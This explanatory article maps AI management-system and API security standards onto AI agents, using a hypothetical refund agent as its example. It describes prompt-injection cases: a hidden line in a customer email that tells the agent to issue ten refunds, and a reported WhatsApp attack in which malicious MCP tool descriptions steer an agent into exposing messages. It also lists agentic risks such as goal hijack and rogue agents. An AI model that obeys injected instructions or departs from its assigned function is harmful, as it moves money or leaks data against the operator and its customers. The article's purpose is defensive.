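# Applying AI management-system and API security standards to AI agents

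## AI agents, APIs and the two families of standards

An AI agent is an AI system that plans several steps and carries them out by calling tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Many of those tools are application programming interfaces (APIs). An API is the defined set of requests that one piece of software accepts from another. For example, a payments company publishes the exact format of the requests a shop's software can send to charge or refund a card. Ordinary programs already made heavy use of APIs before agents arrived. In its review of API risks, ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, reported that API calls made up 54% of all requests at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites.

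Two families of standards and guidance are relevant to organisations that run AI agents. Management-system standards cover how an organisation governs its AI, including who is accountable for it, which risks are acceptable and what records to keep. The main one is ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). API security guidance covers individual API calls, including who sent each call, whether to allow it and how many more to accept. Its main texts are the API Security Top 10 from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, and Special Publication 800-228 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). None of the three documents was written mainly for agents, and people disagree on whether careful interpretation can make up for that.

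### How an agent calls an API

The language model inside an agent only takes in and produces text, and an ordinary program around it handles everything else, including sending requests over the network. The program first gives the model the task and a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the fields that a call must fill in. The model replies with a proposed call in a fixed format that names a tool and gives values for its fields. The program adds the credentials that the API requires and sends the request. It then appends the response, whether data or an error message, to the text that the model works from, and the model proposes its next call. This loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a call, or until the program stops it, typically after a set number of steps.

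Because the model only proposes calls, the organisation can refuse one outside the model, either in the surrounding program before the request leaves or at the API or API gateway that receives it. An API gateway is a server in front of APIs that authenticates, limits, records and forwards requests. An instruction to the model, such as "never refund more than $100", is weaker than either control, since the model may misapply it and an attacker may find words that override it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists minimising an agent's privileges outside the generative model among the cybersecurity problems specific to agents.

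The same paper lists what separates an agent from other AI systems. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside itself (for example, by sending an email, writing to a database or moving money), and adjusts its plan to the results. Nannini and colleagues treat the tool calls as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. Autonomy ranges from a person confirming every action to nobody confirming any.

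An agent's developers can write the connection to each API by hand or use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for finding and calling tools and data sources. With MCP, a small server sits in front of the API or database and publishes a machine-readable list of tools. The agent's program connects to the server, fetches the list, shows it to the model and sends back the chosen call, which the server often turns into an ordinary API request. MCP therefore adds a step, usually without replacing the API. The tool descriptions also add to the outside text that the model reads.

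### A refund agent

A retailer might use an agent to handle refunds that average $40. The agent reads customer email, looks up orders and calls a payments API. It clearly fits the customer-service category in the taxonomy of Nannini and colleagues, where agents retrieve order histories, process refunds or modify orders, and escalate some cases.

A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent fetches the email with one API call and the order with a second. The order is for a $40 kettle delivered four days earlier. The model's output treats the case as covered by the retailer's policy and proposes two more calls, a $40 refund to the original card and then a reply to the customer. The first two calls only read data, but the refund moves money, and nobody at the retailer has reviewed it. If the payments API times out during the refund, a conventional script would follow the retry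 rule its programmer wrote, while the agent's next step depends on how the model responds to the error message. If the first request went through and the model proposes the refund again, the customer may get $80.

Another customer's email ends with a line, in white type on a white background, saying that the refund policy has changed and telling the agent to refund this customer's last ten orders. This is prompt injection, text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because the model receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's words as a single text, with no reliable boundary between them. If the model complies, the agent issues ten refunds, worth about $400 in total at the average refund amount.

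Older injection attacks put the hostile content in the request. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (SP 800-228; Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) gives the example of a "name" field that is short enough to pass validation but contains a database command. The ten refund requests contain no hostile content. Each has a valid format, a real order number and the retailer's own credentials. The hostile text is in the email, which the payments API never receives.

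### ISO/IEC 42001

A management-system standard applies to an organisation rather than to a product. Familiar examples are ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. ISO/IEC 42001, first published in December 2023, covers AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation governs its AI. It shares the clause structure of the other two standards, so a company that already follows one of them can extend its existing system to AI. ISO (2023) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the world's first AI management system standard and as a way to manage risks across an organisation, without going into the details of specific applications.

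The text of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), has its requirements in Clauses 4 to 10, which follow a cycle of plan, do, check and act. For the retailer the cycle would go roughly like this:

- Plan (Clauses 4 to 7). The company works out its role towards the refund agent (did it build the agent, supply it, or only use it?) and writes down what the management system covers. Top management issues an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The company then sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assesses the agent against them and chooses treatments. A separate impact assessment looks at what the agent could do to people, such as customers with a good claim who get a refusal. Clause 7 adds resources, competence and documents.
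- Do (Clause 8). The company runs these processes and carries out the assessments in operation.
- Check (Clause 9). It monitors and measures, audits itself, and puts the results before management.
- Act (Clause 10). It corrects failures and removes their causes.

The retailer must have a method for deciding how large a refund the agent may pay, and must keep evidence that it used the method, but none of this sets the amount. ISO/IEC state in the introduction that the document avoids specific guidance on management processes, and that an organisation can combine other frameworks, other standards and its own experience.

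Annex A is more concrete. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) summarises it as 38 controls under nine objectives. A guide on HackerNoon covers the first six objectives: AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle and data. The other three concern information for interested parties, the use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. Annex A is "normative", ISO's word for text that counts towards conformity, but an organisation may leave out controls if it justifies each omission. It records which controls it has adopted or left out in a statement of applicability.

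The statement of applicability is probably the simplest formal link between the two families of standards. A note to its definition lets an organisation add its own controls to those in Annex A, and the statement must also reflect every risk the organisation has identified and the measure against it. A retailer that has identified an agent issuing excessive refunds as a risk can therefore enter a limit from API security guidance in the statement, and an auditor can check whether that limit is in place.

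ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that an organisation may use it as a guide or seek certification, which requires implementing all the clauses. Accredited certification bodies issue the certificates. DQS, an accredited body that sells this service, describes a two-stage independent audit followed by periodic surveillance. Dhiman writes that a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

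The European standards committee CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 without modification on 13 March 2026, and its members, the national standards bodies, had until September 2026 to make it a national standard. Companies do not have to follow it. For the EU AI Act, European standards bodies are drafting a separate quality-management standard, prEN 18286, which Nannini and colleagues cover in their survey of the Act's supporting standards. Legislators can give ISO/IEC 42001 some legal force by referring to it. Colorado's original AI Act recognised it as a basis for an affirmative defence, according to Dhiman, but the state repealed and replaced that statute in 2026.

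### The OWASP list

OWASP issued its first list of API risks in 2019 and the current one on 7 June 2023. SC Media points out that the entries are categories of common weakness and not specific vulnerabilities. The ten are:

1. Broken object level authorisation: a caller obtains an object that belongs to someone else, such as another customer's order, because the API does not check access to that particular object.
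2. Broken authentication: weak or missing identity checks let an attacker pass as another user.
3. Broken object property level authorisation: a caller may see the order, but can also read or change a field in it that should be off limits.
4. Unrestricted resource consumption: nothing caps the computing power, data or paid services that a caller can use up.
5. Broken function level authorisation: an ordinary account can reach an administrator's function.
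6. Unrestricted access to sensitive business flows: a caller automates a legitimate process, such as buying stock, to a degree that harms the business.
7. Server-side request forgery: an attacker supplies a web address and the server fetches it, which gives the attacker a path to systems that only the server can reach.
8. Security misconfiguration: unsafe defaults, missing patches or error messages with too much detail.
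9. Improper inventory management: old or undocumented versions of an API stay online.
10. Unsafe consumption of APIs: developers check data from another company's API less strictly than they check a user's input.

Numbers 1, 3 and 5 are failures of authorisation, which decides whether a caller may perform a given action on a given resource. Security Boulevard's *OWASP Updates Top 10 API Security Risks* (2023) also notes the range of authorisation flaws in the list and the newer focus on business flows and inventory. In most entries, an outsider abuses a badly protected API. The refund agent is different because the retailer itself has let it in. Numbers 6 and 10 come closest to this problem, because the agent automates a business flow that pays out money and its model acts on whatever the APIs return.

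The list has the least formal standing of the three documents. OWASP's release notes, as quoted in Akamai's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks*, call it a "forward-looking awareness document". It has no clauses for an organisation to conform to. The 2023 edition is still the one in use, and WSO2's *OWASP API Security Top 10*, a guide for programmers, still used its categories in August 2026.

### NIST SP 800-228

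SP 800-228, which NIST published in June 2025, draws on the OWASP list to describe the risks and gives much more detail than the list on how to address them. Chandramouli and Butcher make 26 numbered recommendations, several with sub-points, and sort them by stage and by whether they are basic or advanced. Pre-runtime controls apply while a team designs, builds and tests an API, and runtime controls apply to every live request and response. Within each stage, the basic controls generally need only the connection and the request's metadata. Many of the advanced ones inspect the request's content, which takes computing power and time.

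| Stage | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-runtime | REC-API-1 to 4: a specification for every API, an inventory, named owners | REC-API-5 to 8: labels on each field for permitted values, sensitivity and required permission |
| Runtime | REC-API-9 to 18: encryption, authentication, authorisation, validation, limits, blocking, monitoring | REC-API-19 to 26: checks on field contents, filtering by caller, content scanning, masking of sensitive data |

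Chandramouli and Butcher want every organisation to act on the basic controls immediately and apply the advanced ones to particular APIs according to risk.

The document's premise is zero trust. Chandramouli and Butcher drop the distinction between internal and external callers and move the security boundary to each running copy of a service, whereas the older approach guards the edge of the network and trusts the software inside. Every call then needs five things: encryption, authentication of the calling software, authorisation of that software, authentication of the end user on whose behalf it calls, and authorisation of that user for the resource in question. This matters for the refund agent because it runs inside the retailer's own systems, so a defence at the edge would let its requests through, even though the text that steers it can come from anyone with an email account.

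An organisation can put these checks in one central gateway, split them between a gateway and the applications, or give each application its own gateway. All three designs can achieve all the controls, in the authors' view, though they strongly recommend the last to organisations that put security first. (Butcher works for Tetrate, a company that sells software for that design. The reasons in the text are ordinary engineering ones, such as the risk that an attacker already inside the network bypasses a central gateway.)

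NIST wrote the guideline under its statutory duty to develop security standards and guidelines for US federal information systems. It does not apply to national security systems unless the responsible officials approve. Everyone else may use it voluntarily. Chandramouli and Butcher made a small update on 13 March 2026, adding one appendix that lists the risks and another that lists the controls by life-cycle stage.

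### Where agents appear in the texts

SP 800-228 mentions AI agents in one of its 26 recommendations, REC-API-22, which covers tools that scan API responses for sensitive information. Chandramouli and Butcher note that organisations train generative agents on business data and expose them as APIs, that attackers have used prompt injection to extract such data, and that some organisations now deploy agents to assess what other agents produce. In these cases the agent sits behind the API and the concern is its output, whereas the refund agent is the caller. The general rules still apply to it, because the "end user" of a call may be what NIST calls a non-person entity, such as a service account. But the document has no recommendation written for a caller that chooses its next request by reading a stranger's email, and the 2026 update did not add one.

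ISO's public sample of ISO/IEC 42001, which runs from the introduction to Clause 6.1.1, does not mention agents. The standard still covers them, because it applies to any organisation that provides or uses products or services containing AI systems. According to the introduction, automatic decision-making can also require management beyond that of classical IT, and the refund agent makes such decisions. None of the ten category names in OWASP's API Security Top 10 refers to AI. OWASP has addressed agents separately, in a threat taxonomy and a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which Nannini and colleagues cite as a source that the drafters of European standards have not yet incorporated.

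ISO's vocabulary is changing. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its terms from ISO/IEC 22989 (*Information technology*, 2022), which defines "AI agent" in the broad textbook sense, as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. The definition would fit a warehouse robot as well as the refund agent, and it does not mention language models, tool calls or delegated authority. ISO/IEC 22989 also contains a scale of automation levels, which Nannini and colleagues use to define full autonomy.

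Voting on a first amendment, which covers generative AI, closed on 17 November 2025. The draft, ISO/IEC (2025), would add seventeen definitions, including "foundation model", "large language model", "retrieval-augmented generation system" and "prompt", but none for "agent". The catalogue entry for the European version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), gives 17 March 2027 as the publication date. ISO/IEC registered a second amendment as a project on 26 October 2025. The German standards institute's listing, DIN's *Information technology*, assigns it to the working group on foundational standards but does not give its subject, so it may or may not concern agents.

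The EU's AI Act does not define "agent" either, and Nannini and colleagues regard this as deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. They advise companies not to spend much effort on the classification. They think a provider should begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the refund agent, that inventory would start with three systems (email, orders and payments) and the calls it can make to each.

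## Three views on whether existing standards are enough

These texts barely mention agents, but they may still be adequate, because a general rule can cover a case that its writers never considered. Some security practitioners and consultants think they are adequate if an organisation treats each agent as a privileged account with a named owner. Others, including the US National Security Agency (NSA) and contributors to OWASP, have described risks that they think call for controls specific to agents. Some researchers care less about which document an organisation follows than about whether its software can stop a forbidden act when an agent attempts it. These views overlap, and the NSA and OWASP have each published material that supports more than one.

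### Treating each agent as an owned, privileged identity

Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents*, an article for security managers, recommends governing an agent as strictly as a privileged user, such as an administrator whose account could do serious damage, because an agent acts with delegated authority and often has more access than the person it assists. It recommends giving every agent an owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and a planned end. The article draws on companies' experience with service accounts, which let one program log in to another. Many companies lost track of who was responsible for these accounts and what they could reach, and had to build registers and reviews to regain control.

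The retailer might name its head of customer service as the refund agent's owner and record the agent's purpose as settling refund claims. The agent's account would have access only to the email, order and payment systems. If a human service worker may refund up to $200, the agent's limit would be lower, because Help Net Security recommends giving an agent less authority than the person it supports. The agent would receive short-lived credentials rather than a permanent key stored in its program, and the retailer could withdraw the agent's permissions immediately instead of waiting for a quarterly review.

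This account takes its structure from two existing frameworks. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping an agent means observing which systems it actually reaches and how its actions chain together. Measuring means rating it by its autonomy, the breadth of its permissions and the sensitivity of its data. ISO/IEC 42001 adds routine management, in which the organisation registers each agent, reviews it periodically, retires it when nobody needs it, and keeps logs that tie every meaningful action to one identity.

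Some of this, such as short-lived credentials and automatic expiry, comes from ordinary identity and access management practice, not from the standard, and Help Net Security acknowledges that the principles are familiar. A more defensible version of the claim is that ISO/IEC 42001 gives a company a reason to apply its existing identity controls to agents and a place to record that it has done so.

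*General controls*, a chapter of the AI Exchange, the open guide to AI security from the non-profit OWASP, gives existing standards some support. For each control, it lists existing standards and rates how far each one covers it. It rates ISO/IEC 42001 as fully covering AI PROGRAM, the control for governing AI across an organisation, which includes keeping an inventory, analysing impacts, assigning responsibilities, training staff and organising compliance. This rating is favourable but narrow, since the chapter notes that one could argue the control is out of scope for cybersecurity. It adds that ISO/IEC 42001 does not go into life-cycle processes, such as continuous validation or version control of models, and recommends ISO/IEC 5338 for those.

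The chapter's general advice supports this view more than the rating does. OWASP tells organisations to add AI to their existing security programme and sees no need for a separate secure-development framework for AI. It considers the ISO/IEC 27000 series complete in its coverage of processes. The programme still has to cover attacks during development, attacks through the model's input (including prompt injection) and conventional attacks on the running system.

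Banks are a stricter setting for the same idea, because supervisors already expect them to control the risks of the models they use. IBM Promontory's February 2026 white paper *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions* argues that agents do not require a new, AI-specific governance paradigm. Banks already practise model risk management, which involves keeping an inventory of models, sorting them into tiers by risk and validating them. They also have "three lines of defence", in which business units own their risks, a separate risk function challenges them, and internal audit checks both. When an agent goes wrong, the harm mostly appears as an operational failure, and banks already have incident procedures for those.

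IBM Promontory wants to renew the existing framework rather than replace it, but it calls for large changes. Most of the supervisory frameworks in its comparison are designed for models that stay the same between reviews, while agents adapt continuously. It considers traditional model-risk approaches insufficient for the new failure modes. It wants banks to validate prompts and agent workflows, and to add risk categories for autonomy and for failures of coordination between agents. A bank that followed this advice would still end up with many agent-specific controls.

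IBM sells agent software and consulting, so it benefits if banks conclude that they can go ahead within their existing frameworks. Companies that sell identity-management software would gain from the advice in Help Net Security.

Some government agencies, which have no product to sell, also favour building on existing structures. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, strongly recommends that organisations align agent risks and mitigations with their existing security model. Recommending alignment is weaker than saying that existing standards are enough, and the paper also gives practices specifically for securing agents.

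The best reason for this view is that permissions work whatever caused the agent to go wrong. If the payments API refuses anything over $100 from the agent's account, the retailer doesn't need to know whether prompt injection, a model error or a bug caused the attempt. The ten refunds of $40 are harder to stop, because each is within the agent's permissions. Help Net Security recommends a behavioural baseline, so that activity outside the agent's intended scope triggers an investigation, as it would with an employee. Ten refunds to one customer would probably stand out, but the money might be gone before anyone investigated.

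### Controls written for agents

A separate OWASP project published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its entries are:

1. Agent goal hijack: an attacker's text or data changes what the agent is trying to do.
2. Tool misuse and exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: the agent, or someone exploiting it, uses credentials beyond what the task needs.
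4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: a tool, model or MCP server that the agent relies on is compromised.
5. Unexpected code execution: the agent writes or runs code that an attacker has influenced.
6. Memory and context poisoning: false information planted in an agent's stored context distorts its later decisions.
7. Insecure inter-agent communication: an attacker forges or alters messages between agents.
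8. Cascading failures: one error spreads through connected agents and systems.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: a person approves something harmful because the agent's account of it is convincing.
10. Rogue agents: an agent departs from its intended function.

The hidden line in the customer's email is a goal hijack, and the ten refunds are tool misuse. Some of the other agentic entries closely resemble entries in OWASP's API list; identity and privilege abuse, for example, overlaps with broken authorisation. Memory poisoning and misplaced human trust have no obvious counterpart there.

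The NSA argues more directly that existing defences fall short. In its information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), released in May, the agency accepts that authentication, authorisation and input validation remain necessary, but writes that agent systems introduce risks that established strategies "do not adequately address". Agents can call new tools while running, one agent may accept another's output without checking it, and information from one task can leak into another. The agency does not think organisations can patch these problems one at a time at the interface.

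Part of its criticism concerns MCP itself. Authorisation is optional in the protocol, and the core specification does not require access tokens to expire. A server that a user has already approved can often change what it does without new approval. MCP also does not enforce idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect. This matters if the refund agent repeats a request after a timeout.

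The incidents the NSA collects include both old and new problems. In one, users of a GitHub tool gave it blanket access to their code repositories, which allowed malicious or compromised tools to copy private material into public repositories. The narrower permissions recommended in the identity approach would have limited the damage. In another, a program for testing MCP servers accepted unverified input, which let attackers run code remotely. The NSA describes this as a well-known weakness that had resurfaced.

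The WhatsApp case is better evidence for agent-specific controls. Researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server's tool descriptions steered the agent into exposing the user's messages. To hide the attack, the server presented a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The agent had legitimate access to the messages throughout, so checking its credentials alone would not have stopped the attack.

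The NSA makes nine recommendations, and seven are ordinary security advice: choose maintained software, separate components by trust, validate parameters, run tools in a sandbox, log every call, patch vulnerabilities and scan the network for unauthorised servers. The eighth, signing messages and giving them an expiry time, makes up for checks that MCP lacks. The ninth, which is the most specific to agents, is to treat each tool's output as untrusted input to the next step and inspect it for hidden instructions.

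The NSA says organisations can implement most of this with standard software practices, such as proxies and sandboxes, but cautions that security proxies able to interpret MCP are immature and may give only partial protection. The sheet's account of the problem is therefore more radical than its recommendations. The NSA wrote it as part of its responsibilities for national security systems and defence contractors, which may have reason to be more cautious than a retailer.

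NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Beyond Task Success*, a paper by two independent researchers (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), describes the initiative as extending NIST's efforts to agent identity, authorisation and protocols. NIST also plans control overlays, which select and adjust controls from its existing catalogue, SP 800-53, to suit a particular kind of system. An August 2025 concept paper proposed separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. This is a middle position, in which the general catalogue needs adapting but not replacing.

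ISO and IEC have been drafting ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats to AI systems. It could supplement ISO/IEC 42001 with guidance on attacks, but it addresses AI systems in general and is unlikely to settle how much authority an organisation should give an agent.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, has a longer catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, reports that the July update raised the number of control objectives from 243 to 247, and compares the matrix with other frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 objectives, partly covers 97 and does not cover 5. AIUC-1, a certification standard written for agents, fully covers only 70 and does not cover 104.

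That result arises because AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of those 104 objectives, on matters such as physical security and business continuity, to companion standards including ISO/IEC 27001. The agent-specific standard therefore depends on the general ones. The figures measure overlap with CSA's own matrix, not protection against a misdirected agent. Bregkou works for CSA, which runs an assurance programme based on the matrix.

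A draft gap analysis on a Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) site counts 24 gaps in the matrix's coverage of AI agents. The number deserves little weight because the site labels some of its papers as AI-assisted, CSA does not appear to have published the analysis formally, and an analyst can raise or lower the count by splitting or merging the missing controls. CSA has officially announced an annex to the matrix on catastrophic risks, which covers loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour, and planned to roll it out in four phases from June 2026.

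### Enforcement at the moment of action

A retailer could require a manager's approval for refunds above $100, include that rule in a certified management system, and still have its agent pay out $500 if nothing checks the call to the payments API against the rule. Koch and Wellbrock call this kind of mismatch the "governance-to-action closure gap". Governance documents define what should happen, but they do not identify where software can block a particular action or what evidence would later prove that it did.

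Their paper synthesizes fifteen research papers and nine official frameworks or standards documents. They coded each source by features such as what it measures, where it applies control and what kind of failure it addresses. They ran no experiments and do not claim to have covered the whole literature.

Koch and Wellbrock divide the problem into four layers. Evaluation measures what happened, governance defines what should happen, orchestration determines what may happen now, and assurance shows afterwards whether the controls worked. The software around the model handles orchestration by managing the model's tools, permissions and approvals. They want companies to enforce policy in that software rather than treat it as just a scheduler.

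Some of the research they cite tests agents directly. Agent-SafetyBench put 16 agents through 2,000 test cases, and none scored above 60% for safety, but the paper dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about current agents. *Mind the GAP* found that a model's refusals in text do not reliably carry over to its tool calls. ToolSafe, which checks each step before the tool runs, reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average, leaving about a third of them. The case for enforcement depends more on the advantage of placing the check outside the model than on these rates.

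The synthesis also draws on a 2026 paper by Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, whose policies depend on the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes next and the state of the organisation. Each of the ten refund requests looks acceptable alone, but a policy that takes account of the earlier ones can stop the second or third.

Not every rule belongs at this point, and Koch and Wellbrock offer a test for deciding which ones do. It asks four yes-or-no questions about a requirement:

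- Observability (O): can the system see the relevant event before or as it happens?
- Decidability (D): is the rule clear enough for software to apply?
- Timeliness (T): can the system intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
- Attestability (A): can someone reconstruct the evidence afterwards?

A requirement is a candidate for enforcement during operation if O ∧ D ∧ T holds, meaning that the first three answers are all yes. It belongs primarily in later audit if A ∧ ¬(O ∧ D ∧ T) holds, meaning that the evidence is recoverable but at least one of the other answers is no. Where a rule depends on contested values or context, people have to judge it. Applied to the refund agent, the test might give these results:

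| Requirement | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A manager approves any refund above $100 | O, D and T hold | Software holds the call until approval arrives |
| The agent refunds each order only once | O, D and T hold if the checker can see past refunds | Software blocks the second refund |
| The agent does not treat some groups of customers worse | No single call shows it, but records can | Periodic audit |
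| Goodwill payments are reasonable | D fails | Human review |

Putting a rule in the wrong place can do harm. In Koch and Wellbrock's worked example, a crude rule stops a purchasing agent from using any supplier outside the company's catalogue, including one needed for a legitimate emergency purchase. In another version, the agent reads an out-of-date record and sends an order to an unapproved supplier because nobody tied the supplier check to sending the order.

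They also propose a minimum set of evidence for any action that changes something outside the agent. For a refund, this would include the agent's identity and authority, the policy applied, the order's status at the time, the exact call, the outcome of the check and the payment company's transaction number. A link to the full trace would connect these records. If a company cannot produce this evidence for a risky action, its claims of control are hard to verify.

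The argument about standards is weaker than the argument about enforcement. Koch and Wellbrock relied mainly on scope pages and summaries of the ISO standards, and their 24 sources do not include SP 800-228, in which Chandramouli and Butcher specify checks on live requests and where to place them. For API calls, the gap between policy and action is therefore narrower than the synthesis implies. The gap remains in cases like the ten refunds, because each request can pass checks on identity, permission and format that do not cover the requests' combined effect.

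Koch and Wellbrock also do not think that enforcement can replace governance. They leave some obligations to law, organisational process and human judgement, and someone has to set the $100 threshold before software can apply it.

### Where the views part

Supporters of all three approaches want to limit agents' permissions and record what agents do. They disagree about how much those measures establish, and the disagreement depends on five questions raised by the refund agent.

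- Who answers for an act that nobody approved? Under the identity approach, the agent's registered owner is the obvious person. But the head of customer service approved a purpose and a set of permissions, and never saw the ten refunds. A supplier may have built the agent, and a stranger wrote the email that misled it.
- Does a valid credential show valid intent? It can show that the retailer's agent made the request and had permission to make it. The WhatsApp case suggests that this is not enough, because an attacker can supply the purpose while the agent supplies the credential.
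- Do request limits bound the harm? A cap of 100 requests a minute would let all ten refunds through. A cap on the money paid to each customer would stop most of them, but the software applying it needs to know what the requests mean and what the agent has already paid.
- Do API logs explain behaviour? The payments log would show ten valid refunds, while the hidden instruction sits in the email system. The NSA wants organisations to log the parameters and identities behind every tool call, and Koch and Wellbrock would add the policy decision and the state of affairs at the time. Even those records may not reveal why the model proposed the call.
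- What can a buyer verify? If a supplier runs the agent, the retailer can ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or answers to the 320-question assessment that accompanies CSA's matrix. Neither proves that a check ran before a particular refund, and the retailer may have no access to the supplier's records that would.

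## Accountability and transparency under ISO/IEC 42001

Nobody at the retailer approved the ten refunds, so the company needs another way to show who is responsible for them. ISO/IEC 42001 relies on roles, assessments and records in place before anything goes wrong. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), a conforming organisation "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability" for its role with AI systems. The value of that evidence depends on how closely the documents match what the agent can do.

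Auditors usually start with the statement of applicability. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls* quotes the company's product chief, who regularly sees organizations with a strong AI policy mark half of the Annex A controls "not applicable" without evidence for the exclusions. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Controls List* also lists the statement among the first documents that auditors review. Both companies sell compliance services, but the advice fits the standard, which requires a reason for each exclusion. ISO/IEC also note, under the definition of "control", that a control may not always have its intended effect, so an auditor has good reason to request records of a control in use as well as the document that describes it.

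Anyone preparing the statement should check the control numbers, because at least one vendor's mapping cites a Clause 5.4 and a control A.2.5 that do not appear to exist. The standard's contents page ends Clause 5 at 5.3, and Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) goes straight from 5.3 to Clause 6. In Open Security Architecture's cross-reference to the ISO controls, the group on AI policies ends at A.2.4. The cross-reference includes 37 of the 38 controls counted in Konfirmity's *ISO 42001 Controls*, omitting only A.7.6, on data preparation.

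### Roles and reports of concern

Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibilities for the management system, including who ensures that it conforms to the standard and who reports on its performance. Control A.3.2 requires the organisation to define and allocate AI roles according to its needs. A retailer could probably meet both requirements with a steering committee, without naming an owner for its refund agent. Help Net Security's advice to give every agent an owner is a sensible reading of the standard, but the text does not require it.

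CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft European quality-management standard for the EU AI Act, is stricter on this point. It requires a provider to define responsibilities and decision-making authority for every AI system the standard covers, and to make a specific role accountable for approving risk controls. The provider remains responsible for the results of any of this work it outsources. A company using ISO/IEC 42001 could adopt the same rules voluntarily.

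After naming the head of customer service as the agent's owner, the retailer still has to decide who may edit the agent's prompt, connect a new tool, raise the $100 refund limit or switch the agent off at night. By themselves, a role description and an entry in the retailer's register of agents are weak evidence to show an auditor. A dated decision by the owner, such as a refusal to raise the limit, shows that the role works in practice.

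Naming one person can also misplace blame. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they could not realistically prevent. The head of customer service would be in this position if the retailer blamed them for the ten refunds but let only the finance department change the payment limits.

Data-protection law assigns some of the responsibility for an agent, whatever the retailer's register contains. The Spanish data protection authority published guidance on agents in February 2026. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, the organisation that deploys an agent and determines its purposes remains legally responsible even when the agent processes personal data autonomously.

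Control A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system at any point in the system's life. CEN-CENELEC adapted the ISO/IEC guidance on this control for their own draft, which gives a good idea of what a working process includes:

- confidential or anonymous reporting, open to employees and contractors
- qualified staff with the power to investigate and resolve concerns
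- escalation to management and a timely response
- protection from reprisals for those who report and those who investigate.

The process is optional in the European draft, whereas an organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 must adopt A.3.3 or justify leaving it out.

At the retailer, a customer-service worker might notice the agent citing a refund policy that doesn't exist and report it. An auditor could check what happened to that report and whether contractors know how to make one. A lack of reports is harder to interpret, because it may mean that nothing is wrong or that the agent settles claims without anyone seeing its replies.

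### Risk and impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 has separate assessments that help to catch both losses to the retailer and harm to its customers. Ten fraudulent refunds cost the retailer about $400 but may not harm any customer, while wrongly refusing a $40 claim saves the retailer money but leaves a customer with a broken kettle. Clause 6.1.2 covers risk assessment, Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment, and Clause 6.1.4 covers the AI system impact assessment. ISO/IEC define the impact assessment as a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing impacts on individuals, groups and societies.

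A NIST mapping based on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 pairs the clauses on carrying out AI risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment (8.2 to 8.4) with ongoing monitoring and periodic review. A single assessment before launch would therefore not be enough.

Four Annex A controls add detail. A.5.2 requires an impact-assessment process and A.5.3 requires the organisation to document the results and keep them for a defined period. A.5.4 covers effects on individuals and groups, and A.5.5 covers effects on society. For the refund agent, an assessment might identify these people:

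- Customers with valid claims that the agent refuses. Each loss is small, but refusals may fall more often on people writing in a second language. The retailer could offer human review and have staff check a sample of refusals.
- Customers whose order details the agent sends to someone else. A hidden instruction can request data as easily as refunds. The retailer could restrict each lookup to orders belonging to the sender's verified account.
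- Customers whom the retailer wrongly suspects of fraud. An attacker might write from a stolen email account, and the real owner could lose access to the shop. A person could review the case before the retailer closes any account.
- Customer-service staff, who take over the cases that the agent has handled badly and deal with angry customers.

One retailer's refund agent probably has minor effects on society. The assessment should still record that judgement and the reason for it, because a blank entry would not show that anyone had considered those effects.

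An auditor would expect a dated assessment that covers this agent specifically, the name of the person responsible and evidence that the retailer acted on the findings. For example, if the retailer identified leaked order details as a serious impact, the agent's permissions in the order system should reflect that. The standard lets the organisation choose the method and the risk criteria, and decide whether to show the results to outsiders, so a customer may never learn that the retailer assessed the agent's effect on people like them.

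### Records of tools, design and deployment

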